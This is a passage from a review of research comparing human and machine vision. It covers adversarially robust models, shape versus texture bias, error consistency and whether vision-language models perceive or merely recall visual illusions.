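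The experiment's design forced the four models' scores to average 50%, however human-like the models were. Each image had two possible answers, and the two models it targeted gave opposite ones, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The finding is that no model stood out from the others.

A model that matched people's preferences could have scored well above 50%. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose preferences came from each of the four models in turn, with enough random variation to match the disagreement among the real participants. The model that supplied the preferences agreed with the simulated participants on 85.5% to 87.9% of trials, even on images that targeted it. The other three must then have averaged about 38%. The real scores were all within two points of 50%, so none of the four models captures people's choices on these images.

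The simulation doesn't show how much of the models' behaviour is wrong, because the search looks for disagreements and ignores images that both models get right. Even if two models differed from people on only a few unusual images, the search might find those images, and the models' scores on them would still have to average 50%. The results for models that an image didn't target are therefore more useful for estimating how far people and robust models differ on such images.

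Models did better on images that were not made to target them. The original four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made to divide other models, and the averages for the 17 further models ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. A large part of each targeted failure therefore seems specific to the targeted model, much like the blind spots that metamers reveal. But even the best of the 17 was well below the 85.9% agreement that other people's majority judgements reached on the full set.

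The 17 models agreed with one another on 67.2% of the images, almost exactly as often as they agreed with individual people, so they don't follow a common scheme that people lack. They do seem to share some errors, because two models would agree on only about 60% of the images if every image were equally hard and each model departed from the human consensus independently. Several of the models have similar designs, which may explain part of the extra agreement.

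Researchers can't target an individual person the way they can target a model. If they could, they might find images on which that person disagreed with everyone else. It is therefore fairer to compare the 81.3% agreement between people with the 67.3% for models that weren't targets than with a targeted model's 50%. The fairer comparison leaves a gap of 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0.

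### Stable near photographs, unconstrained elsewhere

Greater robustness didn't bring the models closer to people. Reznik and colleagues found that across the 17 further models, agreement with people didn't correlate significantly with accuracy under attack, accuracy on normal photographs or model size. With only 17 models, they could have missed a modest relationship. But ResNet-101, the least robust of the original four, agreed with people significantly more often than either transformer did on images that targeted other models.

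A likely explanation is that adversarial training controls a model's answers only close to the training photographs. A budget of 4/255 allows an L2 change of at most about 6, a small fraction of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. The training doesn't directly control answers in most of the space between a photograph of a frog and one of a bird, so two models that are stable around every photograph can still divide that space differently.

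In the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, the perturbations that made people see dogs as frogs also went beyond the range covered by training, with budgets of up to 30. The experiments show that the direction a robust model follows from a dog towards a frog is often meaningful to people, but not that the model and people would switch from "dog" to "frog" at the same point, or that they would agree about images reached from other starting images.

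The study by Reznik and colleagues has several limits. All the models were trained for the same type of robustness, while the networks Gaziv and colleagues used were trained with L2 budgets. The study tested only one trained copy of each model, so a quirk of that copy could look like a property of the model's design. The models also differed in their data and training methods, so we can't say why some agreed with people more than others. The images covered eight classes and came from one generator. People had to choose one of two classes, so they couldn't answer that an image showed neither. They could say they were guessing, but agreement was also at chance for the answers they were certain about.

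### Why robust models do better with sounds

Experiments on hearing strongly favour robust models. In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) compared an ordinary network that recognises spoken words with an adversarially trained version. They used each network to predict activity in the human auditory cortex, which functional MRI measures in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They predicted each voxel's activity as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, with weights fitted to people's responses to natural sounds.

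On other natural sounds, the two networks predicted the brain's responses about equally well. But their predictions were also nearly identical, so these sounds could hardly have favoured either network. The researchers therefore created sounds on which the predictions differed, by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ c_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(s_i - V_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - V_i)^2 \Big].$$

For each voxel $i$, $c_i$ is the covariance between the two networks' predictions, which measures how much they rise and fall together across the sounds. The target for $c_i$ is zero. The variances of the ordinary and robust networks' predictions are $s_i$ and $r_i$, and their target, $V_i$, is five times the variance for natural sounds. Without the variance terms, the search could have succeeded with sounds that barely changed either prediction, and any brain response would have been hard to separate from scanner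 noise.

The researchers then scanned six new people. The robust network predicted their responses to the new sounds slightly better than their responses to natural sounds, while the ordinary network's accuracy dropped almost to zero on the new sounds. This pattern held throughout the auditory cortex. The evidence comes from one network design and few people, but the difference between the networks was very large.

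Vision research supports the same conclusion. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* found that most current network models of the visual system are fragile, because imperceptible changes to a picture can greatly alter the brain responses they predict. Prince and colleagues' monkey recordings also supported a robust network over an ordinary one.

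These results are compatible with those of Reznik and colleagues because the studies made different comparisons. Skrill and colleagues compared a robust network with an ordinary one, as did Golan and colleagues in some of their tests. The robust network usually matched people better, even though the search had targeted it too. Reznik and colleagues compared robust models with each other, and neither model in any pair matched people significantly more often than the other. A robust model can therefore match people much better than an ordinary one and still differ greatly from them.

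The two studies also measured different things. Skrill and colleagues fitted the weights to brain responses, so their method could emphasise the features that the brain uses and play down the rest. Reznik and colleagues used each model's own choice between two classes and fitted nothing to people. A model may contain many of the features that people use but combine them differently when it assigns a class. Such a model could predict brain activity well and still put the border between frogs and birds in the wrong place.

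## What do mistakes on pictures that people find easy reveal?

Robust models and people disagree most clearly on images that an algorithm designed to make the models disagree with each other. But models also fail on pictures that people classify at a glance. These mistakes might come from an object's texture, its background, an unusual pose or a quirk of one network, so researchers need a way to separate the causes. The best-known attempt uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

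### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first tested pictures without texture. Standard networks recognised silhouettes and line drawings much less often than people did, but the networks had never seen such pictures in training, so unfamiliarity alone might explain the gap. The researchers then made cue-conflict images using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures to make 1,280 images in 16 classes, including cats, elephants, bottles and clocks. All four networks tested had classified every source picture correctly.

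Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers calculated shape bias as

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where the two counts are the answers that name the shape's class and the texture's class. All other answers drop out. If a model names the shape on 200 pictures, the texture on 600 and something else on 480, its shape bias is 25%.

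| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top three answers were "Indian elephant" (63.9%), a lemur called the indri (26.4%) and "black swan" (9.6%).

The preference for texture comes from the training images rather than the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. With ordinary photographs, a network can often find the right class without learning whole shapes. A network that could see only patches 9 pixels wide had the correct class among its top five answers for 70% of normal ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

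The picture contains evidence for both animals, so "elephant" is a mistake only by convention. Later studies of error consistency, such as *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), count any answer other than the shape's class as an error.

### What the score leaves out

Because shape bias is a ratio, it doesn't show how well a model recognises shapes or textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A model's score can also rise because it has got worse at recognising textures. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) report in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* that a ResNet-50 trained and tested with added noise had a shape bias of 78%, against 21% for the normal version. But it was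 less accurate on altered pictures (43% against 56%), and its error consistency with people was lower (0.18 against 0.21).

Shape bias also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. Kim and colleagues found that when ordinary convolutional networks could use all their labels, they named the shape on 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. Restricting them to the experiment's classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%. These averages would give a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second. The wording of the labels can change the score too. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a bad photo of a dog", and Jaini and colleagues report a shape bias of 80% when it used one phrase per class but 57% when it averaged over 80 phrases.

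The pictures also have flaws. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes or the textures. People's answers agreed at 0.73 for the shapes in cue-conflict images but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't tell that a surface is elephant skin, their answer "cat" shows what they can recognise rather than what they prefer. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer also carries over colour and bits of contour, and spreads the texture across the background, which gives the networks extra evidence for the texture. They also suspect that the icons' outlines of objects nudged people towards shape. The icons can't explain the networks' answers, because the networks didn't use them.

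### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy people and networks lose when a cue is weakened or removed, rather than putting cues in conflict. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using nine large pieces to disrupt the overall shape and 36 small ones to disrupt local shape as well. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced texture, and converting to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people chose from written class names instead of icons, or clicked "not clear". The table shows the share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept.

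| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when small pieces of the pictures were shuffled than when the textures were smoothed. Each piece was about 37 pixels wide, so it still showed plenty of fur or skin. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an eye or a paw, and that the cue-conflict experiment wrongly made this look like a reliance on texture.

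That conclusion may go too far, because the two experiments measure different things. A network can rely on texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still recognize objects without texture when the shape is intact. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which could mislead a network that relies on edges. The researchers chose most of their pictures from those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so the losses might differ on other photographs. The experiment does show that people and the older networks differ most in how well they handle broken-up local shape, and that a network trained on captioned pictures can perform almost the same as people on this test.

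In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) isolated the arrangement of parts more strictly. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network that examines the pieces separately can't tell the two pictures apart. A model scores only if it classifies both pictures correctly, so guessing among the nine classes would succeed about 1% of the time.

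Among 86 models, scores ranged from almost zero to nearly the human level. Two transformers of similar size and ImageNet accuracy (about 75%) scored 24% and 78%. The first was trained on labelled photographs and the second, SigLIP, on pictures with captions. Training on repainted pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias but barely changed this score. Both methods therefore seem to reduce a network's reliance on texture without making it much better at seeing how the parts fit together.

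Doshi and colleagues also looked for the mechanism by restricting which patches of the picture could exchange information in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. Performance collapsed when patches in the middle layers could exchange information only with close neighbours, but hardly changed when they could do so only with distant patches. Success therefore depends on comparing widely separated parts of the picture, at least in this network.

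### Photographs chosen because a model failed

ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs, unlike cue-conflict images and anagrams, which are artificial. Hendrycks and colleagues chose only photographs that were hard for ResNet-50 and clear to the people who made the final selection, so the dataset favours people over models in two ways.

Suppose a model and a person are each right on 90% of 1,000 photographs, and their errors are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 100 photographs the model gets wrong, the model scores 0% on them and the person about 90%, although the two are equally accurate overall. If the researcher kept only the person's failures instead, the scores would be reversed. ResNet-50's near-zero score therefore comes from how the photographs were selected and doesn't measure how much the model differs from people.

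Another network's score is more informative. If its errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it would do about as well on these photographs as on any others. For ordinary classifiers on these 200 classes, that would be at least 90%. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, which shows that networks share weaknesses. This score doesn't measure how often they fail in ordinary use, because the researchers discarded all the photographs that ResNet-50 got right.

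In the 2021 version of the paper, a larger ResNet reached 6.1%, a ResNet-50 trained on about ten times more pictures reached 11.4%, and the best vision transformer reached 28.2%. Two methods that make networks more like people in other ways brought little or no improvement. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's score from 2.2% to 1.7%, and training on repainted pictures raised it by 0.13 points.

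Models have improved a great deal since 2021, and the scores from that year no longer describe the best ones. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports an average of 86.6% on ImageNet-related robustness tests, without training on the specific task. That average covers several tests, so it can't be compared directly with a score on ImageNet-A. Wolff and colleagues note that models now beat people on some kinds of distorted picture.

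### Do mistakes become more human as accuracy rises?

A model that makes fewer mistakes could still make different ones from people. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that error consistency between people and convolutional networks was little better than chance, while the networks were highly consistent with one another. This was also true of CORnet-S, which has feedback connections and which researchers had regarded as the best model of the primate visual system. Its errors resembled those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

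In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. On five sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, people were more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. On the other 12, where models had overtaken people, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like than those of less accurate ones.

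Part of this split may arise because kappa cannot reach 1 when a model and a person differ in accuracy. If a person is right 70% of the time, the highest possible kappa is 1 for a model that is also right 70% of the time, 0.74 for one at 80% and 0.41 for one at 90%. The highest possible kappa therefore rises as a model's accuracy improves towards that of people, and falls as it improves beyond that.

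But error consistency doesn't depend only on accuracy. A model called Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures, beat people by a wide margin overall but had poor error consistency with them. CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with captions, had much higher error consistency with people. Training a ResNet-50 on labels that CLIP had produced didn't make it more robust, so better labels probably don't explain CLIP's result. It seemed to depend on a combination of CLIP's design and its training with captions.

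The training pictures also appear to affect a network's mistakes more than its design does. Geirhos and colleagues found evidence that two networks with different designs trained on the same pictures make more similar mistakes than two networks with the same design trained on very different pictures. Networks may make similar mistakes because they have learned the same shortcuts from the same photographs, while people have learned from something else.

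### Classifying by reconstruction

Jaini and colleagues also tested image generators, which were not trained to classify pictures. To classify a picture with Imagen or Stable Diffusion, they added noise to it and had the generator restore it 16 times, once for each class, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They chose the class whose prompt gave the restoration closest to the original. A third generator, Parti, can directly calculate the probability of a picture given each prompt. The table gives the results on the same 17 sets of pictures.

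| Model, as tested in 2023 | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ViT-L, a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| ViT-22B, a transformer trained on 4 billion pictures | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, averaged over 80 phrases | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
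| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

The generators matched people's shape bias, and Imagen set a record for error consistency. But the most accurate model in the table doesn't make the most human-like errors, and a higher shape bias doesn't always come with more human-like errors either. Parti follows shape far more often than CLIP does, yet CLIP's errors are closer to people's.

Much of Imagen's advantage probably comes from its small input, as Wolff and colleagues' blurring experiment suggested. Blurring pictures halved the remaining gap between a CLIP model's error consistency with people and the consistency between people. Shrinking pictures to Imagen's input size raised the model's consistency almost as much, to 0.35. Stronger blurring also steadily increased shape bias, because it removes fine texture. Small inputs can't explain everything about generators, since Stable Diffusion received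 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and still had a shape bias of 93%. Jaini and colleagues suggest that restoring a noisy picture also favours its coarse structure. But the other two generators, which didn't have Imagen's small input, made errors that were no more human-like than CLIP's.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* shows that the ranking of models also depends on how hard the pictures are for people. It sorts 65 kinds and strengths of distortion by how much they lower people's accuracy, and sets aside those that leave people guessing. On the remaining pictures, vision-language models were the most consistently human-like, while the order of convolutional networks and vision transformers reversed between moderate and severe distortions. Under moderate distortion, when a model and a person both got a picture wrong, several models chose the same wrong answer as the person almost as often as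 another person did. But people agreed with one another more than with any model about which pictures were difficult.

### Where attacks on accurate networks land

If accurate networks rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, attacks on them should alter those parts. Linsley, Feng and colleagues tested this on 283 networks in *Adversarial Alignment* (2023). For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they searched for the smallest alteration that changed a network's answer. They then compared it with a map of the regions people had marked as important for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels.

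More accurate networks needed larger perturbations to fool them (correlation 0.70), but those perturbations matched people's maps less well (correlation −0.53). The average correlation between perturbation and map was 0.38 for MixNet-L, which is 79% accurate on ImageNet, and −0.15 for the most accurate network, which is almost 90% accurate. The perturbations for the most accurate network therefore tended to fall outside the regions people care about. Transformers tolerated larger perturbations than convolutional networks did, but their perturbations matched people's maps less well.

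The attack used only three steps, so the true minimum perturbations may be smaller. The comparison also measures where a perturbation falls, not what it depicts, and Linsley and colleagues didn't show the attacked pictures to people. A perturbation on a monkey's face could be meaningless to people, and one in the background could still suggest another object. The result is good evidence that accurate networks are sensitive to different places from people, but weaker evidence about which features they use.

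### Training on human judgements

Linsley and colleagues also trained 14 networks to attend to the regions people had marked, using a method called the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_i \| P_i(g) - P_i(h) \|^2 .$$

Here $g$ is a map of how strongly each part of the picture affects the network's answer, and $h$ is the map from people. $P_i$ shrinks both maps to a coarser scale, so they have to match in outline as well as in detail. Nearly 200,000 training pictures had human maps.

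Attacks on the networks trained on human maps changed the regions people consider important more than attacks on any other network did. This is close to what the training rewarded, because attacks follow the same gradients that the training penalty shapes. The gain in robustness is more surprising. Fooling a ResNet-50 trained this way took a perturbation with an average L2 size of 14.7. Fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50 took 24.0, but the network trained on human maps was 14% more accurate on ordinary photographs.

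In 2026, Wolff and colleagues used people's mistakes as training data. They left a CLIP model unchanged and trained only a filter for its input, which could strengthen or weaken detail at each level of fineness. When people had classified a picture correctly, the training pushed the model's output towards the correct answer. When people had failed, it pushed the output towards the wrong answer to which the model already gave the highest probability. The results indicated that the best possible filter is probably one that removes fine detail, much as blurring does. The researchers trained and tested the filter on the same pictures, so the experiment can't show how well a learned filter would work on new ones. The training also rewarded the model for failing on the pictures that people failed on, even if its wrong answer differed from theirs.

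Becoming more human-like doesn't generally make a model robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, October 2025) compared 144 models on 105 tests, many of which measure similarity to human behaviour or to recordings from the visual system. A model's average similarity to human behaviour explained 6% of the variation in accuracy under the weakest attack, which had a budget of 0.25/255, and almost none under an attack four times as strong.

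Some individual tests predicted robustness better, especially those that measure shape bias or responses to texture. Hoak and colleagues see this as a promising way to make models more robust. But 105 tests at three attack strengths give 315 correlations, and some would look strong by chance. Adversarial training could also produce the link between shape bias and robustness. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained more strongly against attacks had a higher shape bias. The same networks became worse at handling random distortions, and turning the picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

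### When a mistake points to a feature

A mistake that only the model makes shows which feature the model relied on if changing that feature, and as little else as possible, changes the model's answer but not people's. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a network that confidently labelled a photograph "banana" but classified it correctly when they altered its colours, so colour was at least part of the cause. By the same standard, the anagrams show that some networks make too little use of the arrangement of parts, because the two pictures differ in nothing else. Cue-conflict images support a less specific conclusion, because the "texture" in them also includes colour and pieces of contour.

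Many striking mistakes don't meet this standard. The networks that called the swimming alligator a cliff or a lynx weren't using whatever lets people see an alligator, but the wrong labels don't show what they used instead.

When a model repeats a mistake, the mistake is less likely to be an accident, but its cause is still unknown. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, two runs of GPT-5.4, tested in spring 2026, tended to fail on the same path-following pictures, with a kappa of 0.78. When both runs failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of eight colours 46.5% of the time, which would almost never happen if the model were guessing. Something in the pictures must consistently cause these errors. To identify it, researchers would have to vary the crossings, colours and spacing of the paths one at a time.

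Descriptions of whole scenes also leave it unclear which features models use. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares people's descriptions of pictures with those from a decade of vision-language models. The only type of error that remained significant in the recent models was that they sometimes based their descriptions on different regions of the picture than people did. Knowing which region a model used doesn't identify the feature, because a region can contain an object's shape, texture, colour and surroundings all at once.

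## Do AI models fall for visual illusions as people do?

Nearly everyone makes the same mistake when they see a visual illusion, so illusions are a natural way to test whether AI models share human mistakes. People err in a predictable direction and by an amount psychologists can measure, and they still see the illusion after learning the truth. Some illusions also suggest a particular process behind the mistake. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) attributes geometric illusions to the brain's reliance on relative rather than absolute measurements. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for instance, a circle looks larger among small circles than among big ones.

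Illusions have a serious drawback as a test. The best-known ones are explained all over the internet, so a model can learn what people report seeing without being fooled itself.

### Two equal lines

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length, say 100 millimetres. One has arrowheads at its ends, with fins that fold back over the line. The other has fins that spread outwards, and it looks longer.

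The easiest test is to ask the model which line in the Müller-Lyer figure looks longer, but the answer is almost no evidence of whether the model shares the illusion. A model that has read about the figure is about as likely to name the line with outward fins as a model that shares the illusion.

Shortening the line with outward fins in small steps, and asking again each time, is more informative. Someone who sees the illusion might still choose that line at 95 millimetres, be undecided at 90 and choose the other one at 80. The length at which an observer chooses each line half the time is called the point of subjective equality. Here it is 90 millimetres, which puts the illusion at 10%. An observer without the illusion would switch at 100 millimetres, where the lines are equal. A model that only repeats the textbook answer might not switch at all, even at 50. *Specific visual expertise reduces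 susceptibility to visual illusions* confirms that people become more accurate as the real difference grows, on the Müller-Lyer figure and three others. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) fits response curves of this kind to people and models, using pictures that blend a duck with a rabbit.

Researchers can also look for the illusion in a network's activations. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) provides pictures for training a decoder, a small program that estimates the line's length from these activations. The training pictures contain the same lines and fins, scattered so that they don't form the illusion. If the decoder then overestimates the length of the line with outward fins in the intact figure, the fins have distorted the network's representation of length, or at least what the decoder can read from it.

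If a model shares a human illusion, its errors should go in the same direction as people's, be similar in size, and change with the same conditions. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the effect should disappear without the fins, reverse when the fins swap places, and grow when they make a sharper angle with the line. Matching direction alone is weak evidence, because a model that guesses at random which of two lines is longer will match people half the time.

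### Networks that have never read about illusions

Early studies avoided the problem of recall by using networks without language. The network from 2018 that responded to the "rotating snakes" had learned to predict the next frame of a video. In a follow-up with 1,500 images, *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) found that such networks clearly separated motion illusions from ordinary paintings and photographs. *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid* reports a similar effect in image classifiers shown a grid where people see dark spots flicker at the crossings.

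In *Brain-like illusion produced by Skye's Oblique Grating in deep neural networks*, Zhang, Yoshida and Li (2024) trained networks to tell horizontal bars from tilted ones, then tested them on horizontal bars that look tilted to people, with illusions of different strengths. They also measured the illusion in people. The networks showed human-like illusions, which they can't have learned from a description.

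Gomez-Villa and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained to restore damaged pictures also shift brightness and colour in the direction that people see. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) looked for the source of such effects inside six models that remove noise from pictures. They used 35 illusions in which two patches have the same colour but look different because of their surroundings. At key layers of the main model, the difference in activity between the patches was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the misleading surroundings as without them. Switching off the 140 most sensitive channels in one layer cut the difference in a later layer by 43.8%, compared with 4.7% for random channels. The cut was smaller (median 21.8%) when the researchers chose the channels without using the picture they tested.

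Yet when they inserted this activity into the processing of a picture without the illusion, the output didn't measurably change. A network can therefore respond internally to an illusion even if its output is unaffected. This response can also arise without training. In the trained model, it rose almost perfectly with the strength of an Ebbinghaus figure, and the relationship was nearly as strong in untrained networks. Only the direction was specific to training, since it varied from one untrained network to another.

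### Illusions that aren't there

Vision-language models can answer questions about illusions, but their answers may draw on descriptions of illusions in their training data. *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023) tested such models on five types of illusion and found little agreement with people overall, though larger models agreed more. Larger models may see more as people do, or they may have memorized more of those descriptions.

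In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested whether models see a picture or recall a famous illusion, using pictures that resemble such illusions but are not illusions. The Müller-Lyer look-alike has finned lines of plainly different lengths, and the duck-rabbit look-alike is an ordinary duck. Someone who sees the picture will report what is there, while a model that recognises the Müller-Lyer figure and recalls its explanation will claim that the lines are equal.

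Ullman made look-alikes for ten illusions and simplified control pictures for nearly all of them, then tested eight models on these and the real illusions. On a real illusion, a model passed if it either gave the illusory answer or pointed out that the picture was an illusion. On look-alikes and controls, it had to report what a person would see. The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes this way. The other five models made this mistake less often but did poorly on all three kinds of picture.

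The plain question is better evidence, because the longer one contains a false statement that a trusting person might also accept. The study was small and tested no people, and Ullman alone scored the answers. The leading models also called some of the controls illusions, although the controls weren't designed to resemble illusions. A question such as "Are the horizontal lines crooked or straight?" may be enough to lead a model to treat an image as an illusion.

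*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the idea with fixed answers and 52 human participants. It asked separately how each figure looked and how it really was. Other researchers changed famous figures so that the correct answer reversed. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) did this for six illusions, and *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) did it for 27.

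| Study | Observer | Correct on the famous figure | Correct on the look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinozaki and colleagues | People | 62.5% | 100% |
| | GPT-4o | 75% | 14% |
| | Claude 3.5 | 61% | 0% |
| Vo and colleagues | Average of five models | about 78% | 24% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 92% | 4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% |

The scores aren't comparable between studies. Shinozaki and colleagues required correct answers about both appearance and reality, used people's most common answer to each picture, and counted a model's answers on look-alikes only if it had passed the matching illusion. Sun and colleagues required correct answers to two opposite questions, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?".

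The people in the first row lost points on the real illusions because they fell for them. GPT-4o differed from people on both kinds of figure, doing better on the real illusions and much worse on the look-alikes. It typically answered that one circle in a look-alike appears bigger but the two are really the same size, which nobody would conclude just by looking.

Recall doesn't explain all the errors. When Shinozaki and colleagues removed the surrounding shapes from the look-alikes, people still answered everything correctly, but GPT-4o got only 52% right and Claude 3.5 only 12%. GPT-5 was right on just 52% of Sun and colleagues' altered pictures after the misleading parts were removed. Poor measurement or a habit of answering "the same" could explain those errors. With the misleading parts in place, so that the figure looked familiar, GPT-5's score fell from 52% to 4%, and it stayed between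 0% and 5% even when the change was well above the size people reliably notice. The misleading parts lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score by about 21 points whether or not the picture had been altered, which looks less like pure recall.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's score rose by 64 points for the altered pictures but fell by 84 for the originals. They conclude that the model can see the difference once it stops relying on memory. But a model that had only switched from answering "the same" to answering "different" would produce the same pattern. Language models make a similar mistake with reworded versions of familiar puzzles.

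### Newer models and redrawn figures

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 on new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion also came in a version with the misleading parts reversed and a version without them. Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked about the physical facts, but usually gave it when asked how the picture looked, even after Watanabe had told it those facts.

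Once the truth was stated, the model was asked, "Even so, which line looks longer?" This wording invites the model to name a line, so Watanabe checked which side it named. If the misleading parts had no influence, the model would name the side favored by the illusion half the time across the normal and reversed drawings. When Sonnet could reason before answering, it named that side 85% of the time (95% confidence interval: 74% to 96%), and every time on the Müller-Lyer figure. By this measure or a similar one for yes-or-no questions, the drawing itself influenced Sonnet's answers for 16 of the 25 illusions.

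Both models still reported some illusions that weren't there. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see a triangle between three notched discs. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the triangle, but the models reported a triangle at least 90% of the time. The results were similar for three other figures, including a set of circles that the models called a spiral.

Sonnet matches the expected direction for many illusions, and its answers reverse when the drawing does. But a model that has learned "outward fins make a line look longer" could give the same answers by applying that rule to any new drawing, and Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't separate this from seeing. The experiment also doesn't measure the size of the illusions. Sonnet almost always noticed a real difference of 10%, but the drawings that contained one didn't have the misleading parts. A harder test would use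 lines that have fins and really differ in length, as in Ullman's look-alike. A model that only knew the rule would have no obvious reason to switch its answer at the same difference in length as people do.

Watanabe also tested no people, and a drawing of a famous illusion doesn't always produce the illusion in people. When Shinozaki and colleagues drew the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines should make one bar look longer than another, only 28.9% of their participants saw a difference. Sonnet's answers to Watanabe's Ponzo drawings showed no illusion, but without human answers to the same drawings, we can't tell whether people would have answered differently.

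General scores on illusions are even harder to interpret. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked models about 650 misleading real-world photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. The questions test whether a model can work out what a photograph really shows, so the scores don't indicate whether its wrong answers are the ones people give at first glance.

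### An illusion that models can't name

Another way to limit recall is to use an illusion that few people have written about. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues did this in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026). Their picture had a short sloping line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. Only six of the 131 participants chose that dot, and the average choice was 4.65 dots from the top, counting the top dot as 1. The models tested never named the illusion in 80 attempts.

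Five models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also aimed too low. On a scale from 0 (the top dot) to 10 (the bottom dot), people averaged 4.15 and the models averaged between 4.91 and 7.78. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that models may have absorbed a general human bias from how people describe pictures.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The correct dot is at the top, so every possible error is downwards and the shared direction means little. An observer who always picked the middle dot would score 5, and three of the five models averaged between 4.91 and 5.17. People might favour the middle too, but earlier experiments had already shown that they see nearly horizontal lines as flatter than they are, and there is no such independent evidence for the models.

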